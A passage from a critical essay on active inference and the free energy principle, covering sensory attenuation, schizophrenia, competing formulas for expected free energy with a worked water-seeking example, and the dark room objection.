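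Brown and colleagues also assume that attenuation affects a whole sensory channel for as long as the movement lasts. This would explain why people who are moving are less sensitive even to outside touches, which a forward model cannot predict. The assumption is harder to reconcile with the results when people used a joystick or had their hands 25 cm apart. They still moved the right hand, but the touch on the left finger was attenuated much less.

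A more basic problem is that the force-matching task measures sensation in the wrong finger. To move the right finger, the brain must discount muscle signals from that finger, but participants judge the touch on the left finger, which is at rest. Gating, a general dulling of sensation in a moving limb, is closer to what the theory requires. Its timing may also fit, since *Mere Expectation to Move Causes Attenuation of Sensory Signals* reports that touch can weaken before a movement if people have been able to prepare it. But the effect in force matching seems to be different from gating, as the title of *Predictive attenuation of touch and tactile gating are distinct perceptual phenomena* indicates, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

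### Schizophrenia and delusions of control

Some people with schizophrenia have delusions of control, in which they experience their own movements as caused by someone else. *Sense of agency and its disturbances* describes these delusions as the most common disturbance of agency in schizophrenia and discusses the hypothesis that they result from faulty predictions of what a movement will feel like.

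Shergill, Samson and colleagues (2005), in *Evidence for Sensory Prediction Deficits in Schizophrenia*, gave the force-matching task to 20 patients with schizophrenia and 20 healthy people. The excess force was 43.5 per cent of the force produced in the healthy group and 27.5 per cent in the patients. To match 1 newton, a typical healthy person would therefore press with about 1.8 newtons and a typical patient with about 1.4.

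The patients were more accurate, so poor concentration or the general effects of illness are unlikely to explain the result. Nearly all of them took antipsychotic medication, but they did as well as the healthy group when using the joystick, and their dose did not predict their attenuation.

*Altered processing of self-produced sensations in psychosis at cortical and spinal levels* (Salamone, Enmalm and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary stroking of the skin instead of a motor. The study measured the faintest touch that people could detect on an arm while they or someone else stroked it. This threshold differed less between self-touch and touch by another person in 35 patients with psychotic disorders than in 35 healthy people. In brain scans, however, the difference between the two kinds of touch was not significantly altered in the patients.

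Brown and colleagues simulated the condition by reducing attenuation. Since this alone would have stopped the agent from moving, they also raised the precision of its higher-level beliefs by four units on a logarithmic scale, or about 55 times. The agent could then press, and it matched forces as accurately as the patients had. But it also came to believe that an outside force was pushing back. During a movement, the force sensed from the muscles is always a little less than the brain predicts, because otherwise the reflex would have nothing to correct. An agent that trusts its senses has to explain this shortfall, and an opposing force would do so.

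This is an ingenious account of how one change could make a person's perception more accurate and their beliefs less so, but it doesn't quite reproduce delusions of control. Patients with these delusions feel that someone else is making their movements, whereas the simulated agent believed that something was resisting its movements. Brown and colleagues suggest a link with paranoia but admit this stretches the argument. A faulty forward model would also explain why patients attenuate less, so the force-matching results don't favour either theory.

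The link with delusions also seems specific to the kind of attenuation that force matching measures. *Emergence of sensory attenuation based upon the free-energy principle* describes a comparison in which people with more delusional ideas showed less attenuation in force matching. The drop in the brain's early response to stimulation during movement, which may reflect gating, was not significantly related to such ideas. If gating is what allows movement to begin, we may learn little from delusions about how the brain decides between moving and revising a belief.

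### Correcting a reach in mid-air

Yon and colleagues object that people can watch and correct their own actions. If something knocks a person's arm as they reach for a mug, they notice and adjust. Active inference seems to rule this out, because the brain has to ignore the evidence about where the hand is for the prediction to drive the reach. A single state cannot represent the hand as both by one's side and on the mug. Yon and colleagues describe precision as zero-sum, so giving more weight to the prediction means giving less to the evidence.

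The objection is strong, but a zero-sum trade-off need not be all or nothing. Suppose a hand has to travel 30 cm, and the prediction of its arrival has nine times the precision of the muscle signals. When the hand has covered 15 cm, the agent believes the hand is at 28.5 cm. If a knock then pushes it back to 10 cm, the belief falls only to 28 cm, but the error between belief and sensation grows from 13.5 to 18 cm. The reflexes therefore pull harder and correct the knock, while the agent hardly notices it. The theory can thus explain correction, but it has trouble explaining monitoring, since people don't usually think their hand has almost arrived when it is only halfway there.

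One reply is that the brain discounts the evidence only at low levels of its hierarchy. *The Radically Embodied Conscious Cybernetic Bayesian Brain* proposes that lower precision in the primary senses protects predictions about goals from revision. Higher levels could presumably still track the movement. Yon and colleagues anticipate this reply, accepting that some levels may not distinguish how things are from how the agent wants them to be, but arguing that at least one level must. To correct a reach, the brain needs to represent both the hand's position and its destination somewhere, so anyone who gives this reply concedes much of their point.

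A different reply is that the brain can discount one sense and trust another. In speech experiments, researchers alter how people hear their own voices as they talk, so that "head" sounds more like "had", and the speakers adjust their pronunciation to compensate. *Active inference and speech motor control*, which Clare Press co-wrote six years after the objection, sets out how active inference could explain this. The speaker hears the wrong vowel and changes the prediction of what the mouth and tongue should feel like, and reflexes then move them to match. On this account, hearing can stay precise while the speaker discounts the muscle signals.

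The senses are known to differ in precision. In the rubber hand illusion, people look at a fake hand while their own is hidden, and come to feel that their hand is closer to the fake one than it is. *Enacting Proprioceptive Predictions in the Rubber Hand Illusion* attributes this to vision being more precise than muscle sense.

But trusting vision creates a new difficulty if both senses inform the same belief. Suppose the agent in the reaching example can also see its hand, and vision has ten times the precision of the prediction. When the hand is at 15 cm, the agent believes it is at about 16 cm. This is nearly correct, but it leaves the reflexes an error of little more than 1 cm to correct. The agent needs two estimates, one for where the hand is and one for what the muscles should feel when it arrives. The mathematics allows this, but the two estimates would function much like a belief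 and a desire.

The conflict would also be smaller if the prediction ran just ahead of the hand instead of jumping straight to the mug. The agent would then need strong attenuation only to start the movement. *Enacting Proprioceptive Predictions in the Rubber Hand Illusion* describes the role of attenuation this way. In force matching, though, the effect lasts past the start. People were still pressing too hard when Valè and colleagues measured the force between 2 and 2.5 seconds after the signal to press.

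Yon and colleagues suggest a remedy of their own. Some newer models predict further into the future and make separate predictions about the state of the world and the actions the agent could take. Yon and colleagues would welcome an attempt to treat these two kinds of prediction as beliefs and desires, but point out that this would partly give up the aim of explaining everything by a single kind of state.

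### Can precision explain any result?

Each reply gives theorists another precision to adjust, for a particular level, sense or moment. With enough adjustable precisions, a model could fit almost any behaviour. Brown and colleagues already explain several conditions with two settings. Too little attenuation produces the immobility of catatonia, and adding overconfident beliefs about movement produces delusions. Weak beliefs about movement with normal attenuation might explain why people with Parkinson's disease move so little.

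*I overthink—Therefore I am not* reports that researchers disagree about whether psychosis involves too much precision in prior beliefs or too little. It suggests that both may be right, because different experiments may test different levels of the hierarchy. That is possible, but if researchers choose the level after seeing the result, the theory has not predicted that result.

Still, some of its predictions came before the data. Brown and colleagues predicted that people with functional movement disorders, whose symptoms do not come from damage to the nervous system, would also lack the force-matching illusion. *A Bayesian Account of the Sensory-Motor Interactions Underlying Symptoms of Tourette Syndrome* reports that these patients do match forces more accurately than usual. The evidence also fits their suggestion about Parkinson's disease reasonably well. In *Sensory attenuation in Parkinson's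 disease is related to disease severity*, all 18 patients still pressed too hard on their own finger, though how much varied with disease severity and the dose of dopamine medication.

A stricter test is to measure precision separately and see whether it changes as the theory requires. Asimakidou and colleagues did something close to this with healthy people who differed in positive schizotypy, a tendency towards unusual perceptions and beliefs. Those with higher schizotypy showed less attenuation. If attenuation is a loss of sensory precision, they should have been better than others at telling their own touches apart, but they were worse, and only for touches they produced themselves. A defender of the theory could fairly answer that the precision a brain assigns to a signal may differ from how well the person can discriminate it. The theory would then need another way to measure the precision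 the brain assigns.

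## Does planning minimise the same quantity as perception?

Reaching for a mug corrects an error that already exists, but planning involves choosing between actions that haven't produced any sensations yet. F is a function of the current observation. A thirsty traveller at a fork in the path has the same sensations whichever way she is about to turn, so she can't use F to choose between the spring on the left and the well on the right. The models that represent velocity and acceleration can extrapolate slightly ahead, but they can't compare two routes.

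In 2015 Friston, Francesco Rigoli and others introduced a second quantity for planning, expected free energy, or G. It scores each policy, which is a sequence of actions the agent might carry out, and the agent favours policies with low scores. Da Costa and colleagues describe F and G as "two complementary objective functions". F measures how well the model fits sensations that have already arrived, while G measures how well a policy is likely to serve the agent's preferences. On the standard account, perception and planning therefore minimise different quantities. The claim that they share a principle depends on whether G follows from F.

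### The argument from self-consistency

Parr and Friston present the usual argument as a reductio ad absurdum. An agent that infers its own actions needs prior beliefs about which policies it will follow. If it minimised free energy but didn't expect its policies to do so, it would infer and carry out policies that fail to minimise it, which is a contradiction. The agent must therefore believe that it will choose the policies with the lowest expected free energy.

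This argument is weaker than it looks, because free energy is always relative to a model, and the model includes beliefs about policies. An agent that expects to turn left at every fork, and does so, confirms its own predictions and remains consistent even if it dies of thirst. *Deep temporal models and active inference* refers to "equipping subjects with the prior beliefs" that their policies will minimise G, which fairly describes what the modeller does.

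Even if the argument works, it shows only that the agent should expect to minimise some free energy of the future, without establishing which formula defines it.

### Likelihoods, transitions and preferences

Most models of planning divide the world into a finite number of states and time into steps. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, describe the usual components. The matrix A holds the likelihoods, with one column for each state that lists the probability of every observation in that state. B holds the transitions. It has a separate matrix for each action, which gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. The preferred outcomes, usually called C, are a probability distribution over the observations the agent would like to have. (Some models define C over states instead, which causes trouble later.)

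Suppose the traveller has three options. The spring always flows. The well is either full or dry, and she believes it is full with probability 0.9. The pump is faulty and delivers water on nine pulls out of ten, at random. At each place, she gets only one pull or one bucket before she has to move on.

In this example, A gives the probability of water as 1 at the spring, 1 at a full well, 0 at a dry well and 0.9 at the pump. Under B, she moves to the place she chooses, and the water level in the well doesn't change. C is 0.9 for water and 0.1 for no water.

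C expresses how much she wants water, although it looks like a forecast. Whether a probability distribution can represent a desire is a separate question. Modellers have to choose the numbers in C, and Torresan and colleagues complain that the literature has hardly examined how to do so. They compared four versions of C in a simulated grid world. Agents with intermediate goals on the way to the final one performed best, but learned less about how their actions changed the world.

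### Two ways of writing G

To score a policy π, the agent first uses A and B to predict the states and observations it would lead to, q(s|π) and q(o|π). One common definition of G is then

G(π) = D_KL[q(o|π) || C(o)] + E[H(p(o|s))]

The divergence is the risk, or how far the predicted outcomes depart from the preferred ones. H stands for entropy, the average surprise of an outcome. It is zero when the outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. Its average over the predicted states is the ambiguity, which measures how unpredictable the observations would be even if the agent knew the state. (Economists use "ambiguity" for not knowing the odds, which is nearly the opposite.)

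The other common form is

G(π) = −E[ln C(o)] − E[D_KL[q(s|o,π) || q(s|π)]]

The first term is the expected surprise of the outcomes when C supplies the probabilities. It is low if the agent is likely to get what it prefers. The divergence is the information gain, or how much the outcome is expected to change the agent's belief about the state. Because of the minus sign, a policy scores better if the agent will learn more from it.

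The two forms are equal because information gain is the entropy of the predicted outcomes minus the ambiguity. All the variation in outcomes is informative about the state if each state produces a fixed outcome, and none of it is if outcomes vary at random regardless of the state. For models that also learn the matrices A and B, Torresan and colleagues add terms for information about those matrices.

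This second form explains much of G's appeal. Designers of artificial agents often add an exploration bonus to the reward function by hand, but here the bonus seems to follow from the mathematics. The bonus is also the usual answer to the objection that an agent that avoids surprise would hide in a dark room.

### Why the traveller gambles

The table gives the scores for the three options, using natural logarithms.

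| Policy | Chance of water | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected surprise under C | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.105 | 0 | 0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |
| Well | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| Pump | 0.9 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 |

The well has the lowest G, even though it may leave her thirsty and the spring always provides water. The well's predicted outcomes match C exactly, so its risk is zero. The spring provides water more often than C specifies, and any departure from C raises G, even one that is better for her. Going to the well instead of the spring adds 0.220 to her expected surprise, but she gains 0.325 in information by finding out whether the well is full. The pump is as likely as the well to provide water, but she would learn nothing from using it because she already knows that it fails one time in ten.

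Someone who only maximised the chance of water would go to the spring and have no preference between the well and the pump. A reward maximiser may still give up some reward for information, but only if it can use that information. If the traveller needed water every day and the well was closer to home, one look into it could save her many long walks. An agent that minimises G values information about the well even if it will never pass that way again.

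The result depends on the strength of the preference. If C gives water a probability of 0.99, the spring scores 0.010 and the well 0.144, so she chooses the spring, the safe option. Her choice changes at a probability of about 0.963, so a modeller who wants cautious behaviour can get it by setting the probability near or above that value.

Matching C also has the stranger consequence that the traveller can prefer a less reliable well. With C at 0.9, a well that is full with probability 0.95 scores 0.017, which is worse than the 0 scored by a well that is full with probability 0.9.

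G usually affects how probable each policy is, rather than fixing which one the agent chooses. In the rule that Torresan and colleagues describe, a policy's probability is proportional to the exponential of −G − F. F is lower the better the policy explains the observations so far, so an agent halfway down a path finds it likely that it is following a policy that leads there. Before the traveller sets out, F is the same for all three options, so the probabilities depend only on G. She goes to the well with probability 0.38, the spring with 0.34 and the pump with 0.28. Many models multiply G by a precision, which makes the agent favour policies with low G more strongly. With a precision of 10, the probabilities become 0.72, 0.25 and 0.03.

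### G is not F carried into the future

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, asked what one would get by extending F to future observations as directly as possible. They required the result to keep two properties of F: it should compare the agent's belief after an observation with its model, and it should never be smaller than the expected surprise. They call the formula that meets both conditions the free energy of the future:

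E[ln q(s|o) − ln p̃(o,s)]

Here p̃ is the agent's model with the preferred outcomes built in, and the average is over the states and observations that the policy would lead to. Written the same way, expected free energy is

G = E[ln q(s|π) − ln p̃(o,s)]

The formulas for G and the free energy of the future differ only in their first term, which is a belief about states. The free energy of the future uses q(s|o), the belief the agent would hold after seeing the outcome, just as F uses the belief that follows an observation. G uses q(s|π), the belief before the outcome. G therefore equals the free energy of the future minus information gain.

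Millidge and colleagues conclude that the drive to seek information is in G "by construction" and does not come from minimising free energy. Extending F directly into the future gives a quantity that contains information gain with the opposite sign. This is because the complexity term in F penalises changes in belief during perception, and the same term applied to the future penalises expected changes in belief.

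They also say that an agent minimising the free energy of the future would explore as little as possible. That is slightly too strong for the traveller, who would be indifferent to information, not averse to it. At the well, complexity would add 0.325 to her free energy, but inaccuracy would add nothing because the outcome would be perfectly explained. At the pump, complexity would add nothing and inaccuracy would add 0.325. The totals are equal, so she no longer has a reason to gamble and goes to the spring.

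Their point about surprise is harder to answer. The free energy of the future is an upper bound on expected surprise, so an agent that reduces it limits expected surprise. G is normally a lower bound, equal to expected surprise minus a quantity that is never negative, so an agent can reduce G by increasing that quantity. The traveller does this when she picks the well, where her expected surprise is three times what it would be at the spring. This is an odd result for a theory that starts from the idea that living things avoid surprise.

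Millidge and colleagues also propose a replacement, the free energy of the expected future. The agent keeps one model of what is likely to happen and another of what it wants to happen, and chooses the policy that minimises the divergence between them. Millidge and colleagues show that this divergence reduces to F once an observation has arrived, so one formula could serve for both perception and planning. Their proof assumes that preferences about the present are of no use to an agent.

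The three candidates rank the traveller's options differently:

| Policy | Free energy of the future | Expected free energy (G) | Free energy of the expected future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Well | 0.325 | 0 | 0 |
| Pump | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

Their replacement is derived more cleanly than G but doesn't produce more sensible behaviour in this case. It includes the same information gain as G but omits the penalty for ambiguity, so the faulty pump becomes as attractive as the well. An agent using it could be drawn to noise it can learn nothing from, just because the noise's outcomes occur with the preferred probabilities.

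### Treating future sensations as hidden states

Parr and Friston had tried a different solution a year earlier. They treat future sensations like hidden states of the world, since both are unknown, and the agent forms beliefs about what it will sense. A single generalised free energy covers the past and the future, with past outcomes as observations and future outcomes as hidden states that will later be observed.

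In this version, preferences enter the model directly as a prior over future outcomes, and no longer through a special belief about policies. This prior pulls the agent's expectations towards what it prefers. The distortion adds to the free energy, and it adds least for policies that would lead to the preferred outcomes anyway. Parr and Friston give the example of shopping for dinner, where we would have no reason to buy the ingredients without the belief that we will end up eating. They show that beliefs about policies take the same form as in the older scheme but depend on different quantities.

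Champion, Bowman and colleagues, in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, found a problem in the derivation. It treats the outcomes the agent prefers as the outcomes its model predicts, though there is no reason these should be the same. One could separate them by giving the agent one prior over states for what it expects and another for what it prefers. But the derivation also needs the two resulting models to share the likelihood p(o|s) and the posterior p(s|o). Bayes' rule then makes the two priors proportional, and since each must sum to 1, they are identical, so the traveller would have to expect to be near water exactly as often as she would like to be.

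This is a serious fault in a theory of planning, because an agent whose expectations already equal its preferences has nothing to plan for. Champion and colleagues note that more recent presentations avoid this fault by not assuming a shared posterior.

### Four formulas with one name

Giving up the shared posterior doesn't settle what G is. Champion and colleagues count four formulas for it in the literature and ask whether all of them follow from one definition. Two are the forms given above, risk plus ambiguity and expected surprise minus information gain. Another measures risk over states instead of outcomes:

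D_KL[q(s|π) || C(s)] + E[H(p(o|s))]

The last rearranges this into an expected energy minus an entropy, so policies score better if they keep many different states reachable.

Champion and colleagues prove that the two formulas based on preferred outcomes are equal, that the two based on preferred states are equal, and that the outcome-based value is never larger than the state-based one. The proof assumes that the agent's forecast and its preferences use the same matrix, A, to relate states to outcomes.

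That assumption limits the preferences an agent can have. In their example, the first of two outcomes has probability 0.6 in the first state and 0.4 in the second. An agent may prefer that outcome with probability 0.8, but no mixture of the two states can produce it more than 60 per cent of the time. Solving for the preferred states gives values of 2 and −1, which cannot be probabilities. A modeller can avoid the conflict by defining preferences over states alone or over outcomes alone. Working programs do this, but they then minimise different quantities under the same name.

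The outcome-based formula, under which the traveller goes to the well, also has no derivation that Champion and colleagues consider rigorous. The state-based formula does have a derivation, which starts from the assumption that the agent will reach its preferred states at some future time. But that derivation does not justify minimising the outcome-based quantity. The outcome-based quantity is never larger than the state-based one, so it can be small while the state-based one is still large.

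Friston and colleagues have shown that the definitions coincide when there is almost no randomness in how states produce sensations. But ambiguity is then zero, which rules out the faulty pump. In applications, they keep the ambiguity term so that agents seek out situations where their senses are reliable. That may be good engineering, but the term still has no derivation in the noisy conditions where it matters. Champion and colleagues say that researchers now recognise F and G as "very different". Planning still depends on F, because minimising it gives the agent its belief about the current state, from which every forecast starts.

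### Planning without G

Kenny does without G because of the disputes over it. He also treats future states and observations as hidden variables, but in his account the agent minimises only one divergence, between its beliefs about the whole sequence of events and its model of that sequence. The part for the past is F, and the part for the future is the divergence between the states the agent predicts and those its model makes probable. Actions need no separate treatment because the description of each state includes the action under way.

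Kenny also traces the error in the standard derivation of G to two approximations. One is that the agent's belief about a future state is the same before and after it sees the outcome. The other replaces the model's joint distribution with the agent's own posterior multiplied by the preferred outcomes. Together they make states and outcomes statistically independent, so the agent can't learn anything about the state from the outcome, and the information gain that the derivation is supposed to produce is zero.

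Without either approximation, the expected value of F is Kenny's divergence plus the entropy of the predicted outcomes. He suggests that his criterion, which subtracts this entropy, may protect an agent from overconfidence about the distant future, but says only experiments can show whether that helps. A firmer advantage is that standard algorithms are guaranteed to reduce a divergence at every step, whereas they have no such guarantee for G under any definition.

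This is the simplest of the proposals, and it uses one quantity for both perception and planning. It has no separate C, so the agent's goals have to be in its model of how the world unfolds, which must make it probable that the agent will be fed, warm and safe. Kenny's criterion also drops the direct reward for information. The most closely related quantity favours a wide spread of future states, which keeps the agent's options open but doesn't lead it to seek information.

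### Building the curiosity into the priors

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, keep G and derive it from an F with extra priors. Their model contains the usual predictions, a prior for the preferred states, and three "epistemic priors". One makes a sequence of actions more probable if it leaves many future states open. Another favours states with predictable observations. The last favours observations that would teach the agent about the fixed features of its world, such as which arm of a maze holds the food. With these priors in place, they prove that

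F = expected G + complexity + a constant

where complexity is the cost of moving beliefs away from the model's predictions. An agent that minimises this F therefore trades G off against complexity and does not simply minimise G.

The proof is sound, but the result depends on the priors, which Nuijten and colleagues openly say they constructed so that G would appear. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the prior is fixed before the evidence comes in. Here the priors change whenever the agent's beliefs do, so the algorithm has to search for a belief that is consistent with the prior it generates. It found one in all their tests. This establishes that G-based planning can be written as minimising an F. But the free energy principle doesn't require an agent to have these particular priors, so the appetite for information is still an added assumption, now built into the priors.

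Simulated agents with and without the epistemic priors searched for food in a T-shaped maze. The food was in one of two arms, and a cue in a side passage showed which. Across 200 runs, agents with the priors always visited the cue and found the food. Agents without them never visited the cue and found the food about half the time, no better than guessing.

A second maze added random movements and the option of a safe but smaller reward. Agents with the epistemic priors succeeded in all 200 runs. Standard planning with G succeeded in 61 per cent and visited the cue in only 66 per cent. Standard planning scores fixed sequences of actions, so it can't account for the agent deciding what to do after it sees the cue. *Sophisticated inference*, a version of active inference that models how beliefs will change along the way, succeeded in 94 per cent.

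In a larger task, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only the squares around it. Here the epistemic priors made no difference. Agents succeeded in 89 of 100 runs with them, and in 89 without them if they had a correction that stops planners from assuming good luck. Agents with neither succeeded in 4. The agents came across the information they needed as they moved around, so they didn't need to seek it.

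These results show that the priors work as their designers intended, but not that minimising G is better than maximising reward. A reward maximiser that planned for how it would use the cue would also visit the cue, since knowing where the food is doubles its chance of getting it.

### Do people choose as G predicts?

Simulations can show what G implies, but testing whether brains use it requires experiments. Da Costa and colleagues list twenty applications of the discrete models and present only two as empirical findings about the brain or human choice. One is a brain-imaging study of dopamine activity, and the other is an experiment they cite as evidence that people minimise surprise rather than maximise utility. Most of the rest are simulations of behaviour researchers already knew about, which is weak support for a theory with adjustable preferences.

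More recent simulations at least show how minimising G differs from pursuing other objectives. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, put agents in a grid of 25 squares with food sources in opposite corners. Food came and went, and an agent that ran out of energy died. Agents that minimised G, and whose only preference was to avoid running out of energy, mostly stayed near one food source. Agents designed to maximise the variety of their future actions switched between the two.

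The design of the grid explains much of this. An agent standing on a food source could tell for certain whether that source had food, but everywhere else its signals were as random as a coin flip. Each step between the corners therefore carried 0.693 more ambiguity than staying put. An agent that minimises G can seek information and still prefer to stay where it is, if its senses are reliable there. An experimenter could give people or animals a similar task and see which agent they resemble.

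Comparing G with a model that cares only about reward would be an easy test to pass. Suppose that preferences follow rewards, so that C(o) is proportional to exp(βr), where r is the reward and β its weight. Suppose also that people choose policies with probability proportional to exp(−γG), where γ is the precision. Their choices then depend on

γβ × expected reward + γ × information gain

An ordinary reward model with a bonus for information has the same form as expected free energy, G, with separate free weights for reward and information. If researchers fit both β and γ to people's choices, the two models make identical predictions. An experiment in which G predicted choices better than reward alone would show that people value information. Many theories allow for that, so the result would not show that people minimise expected free energy.

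G makes a distinctive prediction only if something other than the choices fixes γ. If γ were fixed at 1, for instance, researchers could measure β from choices that involve no information, and G would then predict exactly how much reward people should give up to learn something. A physiological measure of precision could also fix γ, if researchers agreed on the measure beforehand.

The traveller's choice between the well and the pump suggests a simpler experiment. Both offer the same odds, and she will never return to either, so anything she learns is useless to her. If people minimise G, they should still prefer the well, because they can learn something from it. A reward maximiser would be indifferent, however far ahead it planned. If people showed no preference, a defender of G would have to explain why. If they preferred the well, the reward models would need a bonus for curiosity.

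## Why does the agent not stay in a dark room?

The best-known objection to the free energy principle is that an agent whose only aim is to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there, even if it starves. Each moment in the room brings the same sensations as the last, so the agent can predict them almost perfectly. Animals don't behave like this, so either they do more than minimise surprise or they find the room more surprising than it seems. A bonus for curiosity is one of several answers to the objection.

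The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith raises the objection again in his latest book. Lundh (2026) quotes him in a review of the textbook *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, but thinks the objection fails.

Sims (2017), in *The Problems with Prediction*, finds three separate questions in the dark room:

- What fixes the states that an animal expects to be in?
- Why do animals explore and play?
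- Does the theory have any empirical content, or could it accommodate whatever animals did?

A theorist who lets evolution supply an animal's expectations can explain why it expects food and daylight, and so why it doesn't stay in a dark room. But the theorist could explain almost anything else in the same way, which can make it harder to answer the objection that the theory explains too much.

Sims also considers an easy answer, that some behaviour has nothing to do with surprise. A simple trial-and-error mechanism could make an animal consume any reward within reach, and that animal would leave the room to eat. Accepting this means giving up the claim that one principle covers both perception and action. Some theorists try to keep the claim by treating even habits as simple predictions, but then avoiding surprise is again the only motive, and they still have to explain why an animal would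 leave the room.

### Surprise depends on the model

Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) give the standard reply in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, which is written as a conversation between them. Friston distinguishes how much sensations vary from how improbable they are under the agent's own model. Sensations in a dark room hardly vary for any agent. But if an agent's model predicts light, food and change, darkness is improbable for that agent, and it will leave. Friston adds that dark-room agents do exist, since some animals have evolved to live in caves.

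Expecting a rich environment is part of why the agent leaves a dark room, but it isn't enough. Suppose an agent gives darkness a probability of 0.01 and divides the other 0.99 equally among eight sights it might see outdoors. The surprise of darkness is 4.61 and the surprise of each sight is 2.09, so the agent goes out. If there are a thousand possible sights instead, each has a surprise of 6.92, and the dark room becomes less surprising even though the agent expects to be outdoors 99 per cent of the time. With N equally likely sights, going out is less surprising only if the probability of darkness is below 1/(N + 1), so the room becomes more attractive as the number of possible sights grows.

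Expected free energy, the score that active inference agents use for planning, partly removes this difficulty. It compares the whole range of predicted outcomes with the whole range of preferred ones, so variety does not worsen the score if the agent prefers it. The ambiguity term still penalises variety that comes from pure noise.

| Option | Expected surprise | G if each sight is informative | G if the sights are noise |
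|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 4.61 | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| Outdoors, 8 sights | 2.09 | 0.01 | 2.09 |
| Outdoors, 1,000 sights | 6.92 | 0.01 | 6.92 |

*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) describes expected free energy as an elegant solution to the problem. Yet the reason it gives is that a human does not expect to spend long in a dark room, though a bat might. The result in the table also depends on what the agent expects. If the agent gave darkness a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.01, the dark room would be the best option in every column.

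The low probability of darkness could come from the body, since anyone who stays in the room gets hungry and thirsty. However, hunger drives the agent out only if it has a fixed prior for being fed, which persists even when everything it has learned implies that it is about to starve. Without that prior, hunger in a dark room is easy to predict. *The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) quotes the philosopher Colin Klein's forecast for someone lying there with their eyes shut: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". An agent with an accurate model of its body would make the same forecast, and each hunger pang would confirm it.

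### Four robots at a football match

Thornton worries that theorists can always make the room surprising by choosing a suitable model. He imagines four camera robots filming a football match. All of them minimise surprise, but they calculate probabilities differently. A blob of pink appears in the corner of the picture. One robot takes it for an unlikely solid object and crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view. Another judges the image by its own statistics, finds nothing odd and does nothing. A third expects texture everywhere and wanders into a back room, where it looks at a tartan flag. The fourth recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

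Friston replies that evolution, or a designer, would select the robot with the lowest average free energy. Clark objects that someone first has to decide what the robots' job is and how long a period to average over. Friston answers that their job is to keep free energy low over time. But in Thornton's story, the robot that does nothing has very little surprise, and someone who wanted a film of the match would not choose it. The comparison therefore needs a standard other than free energy for what makes a robot useful or an animal fit.

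Friston accepts that part of his position is a tautology. "Dark-Room agents can only exist if they can exist," he says, comparing this with natural selection, where the fit are those that survive. Sims notes that few people deny that natural selection is an empirical theory. The comparison is fair, but biologists can often measure how a trait affects survival before they see which animals survive. To do the equivalent here, researchers would have to measure what an animal expects before they see what it does.

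Sun and Firestone make the charge of emptiness by comparing the theory to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that reinforcement explains all behaviour. Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves and play music in private, though nobody rewards them for it. Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves. Chomsky replied that this was either false or so broad that it applied to any behaviour and explained nothing.

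Sun and Firestone see the same dilemma in the claim that people leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't stay in them. Perhaps people don't predict this. If theorists are allowed to assume that they do, they can also explain dancing by a prediction that one won't stand still, and charity by a prediction that one will do good.

### Controlled optimism

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), answer that a living agent's predictions have to be biased towards good outcomes. The body still predicts adequate blood sugar during a famine, and this keeps the animal foraging. Optimism at higher levels is more flexible. For example, how much relief people get from a placebo depends on how confidently they expect it. The optimism is "controlled" because agents that expect too much are soon disappointed and give their later predictions less precision.

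This reply lists where strong predictions come from, so it does more than restate the problem. Some are innate, and others gain precision when an agent repeats an action or learns from parents and peers. Sun and Firestone had asked how a fixed prediction such as "I drink water when I'm thirsty" could allow for a religious fast or a hunger strike. Van de Cruys and colleagues answer that social expectations can temporarily be more precise than signals from the body.

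If repeating something strengthens the prediction of it, staying in a dark room should get easier with time. But Sun and Firestone observe that several hours in such a room would be boring and several weeks unbearable.

Van de Cruys and colleagues explain boredom better by proposing that agents come to expect their prediction error to keep falling. A room with no error left to remove would disappoint them. This could well be true of people, but an agent that prefers falling error to low error is no longer simply minimising error, because in the room it already has as little error as it could get.

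In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone add an intravenous drip, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs to the dark room. Someone in this "Homeostatic Room" would satisfy every innate prediction about blood sugar, water and temperature, but would presumably still want to leave. A theorist can explain this by adding optimistic predictions about seeing friends and going on hikes. Sun and Firestone reply that these count as optimistic only because the person wants friends and hikes, since an ascetic who looks forward to a day of solitary meditation is optimistic too. On their view, "optimism" brings desires back into a theory that was supposed to do without them.

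A defender could drop the word and say only that some predictions have high precision and others don't. That would avoid the charge of smuggling, but it would leave open which predictions have high precision. Lundh has a different doubt. The textbook attributes an implicit optimism to all living organisms, but Lundh finds it hard to believe that a bacterium has beliefs about how likely events are.

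People also act to prevent what they predict. Someone going out for the evening predicts that they will drink too much, so they take less cash and ask their friends to keep an eye on them. If agents act to fulfil their predictions, this person should instead drink more, and friends who share the prediction should help. Planning models can avoid this absurdity by separating preferred outcomes from forecasts, so that only the preferences make a policy attractive. The agent then tries to fulfil only one of its two kinds of prediction.

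Van de Cruys and colleagues insist that their account is highly testable because, once a researcher has specified an organism, its niche and its initial expectations, everything it does must follow from minimising long-term prediction error. They also argue that ordinary psychological explanations, such as "people give to charity because they want to be charitable", are just as circular. That is a reasonable objection to circular explanations based on desire, but it doesn't make explanations based on predictions any less circular. The theory is testable only if theorists fix the list of expectations before the test. If the list covers only what the body needs to survive, the theory seems to wrongly predict that people would stay in the Homeostatic Room. If theorists may extend the list each time someone leaves a room, no behaviour could count against the theory.

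### Curiosity about the long run

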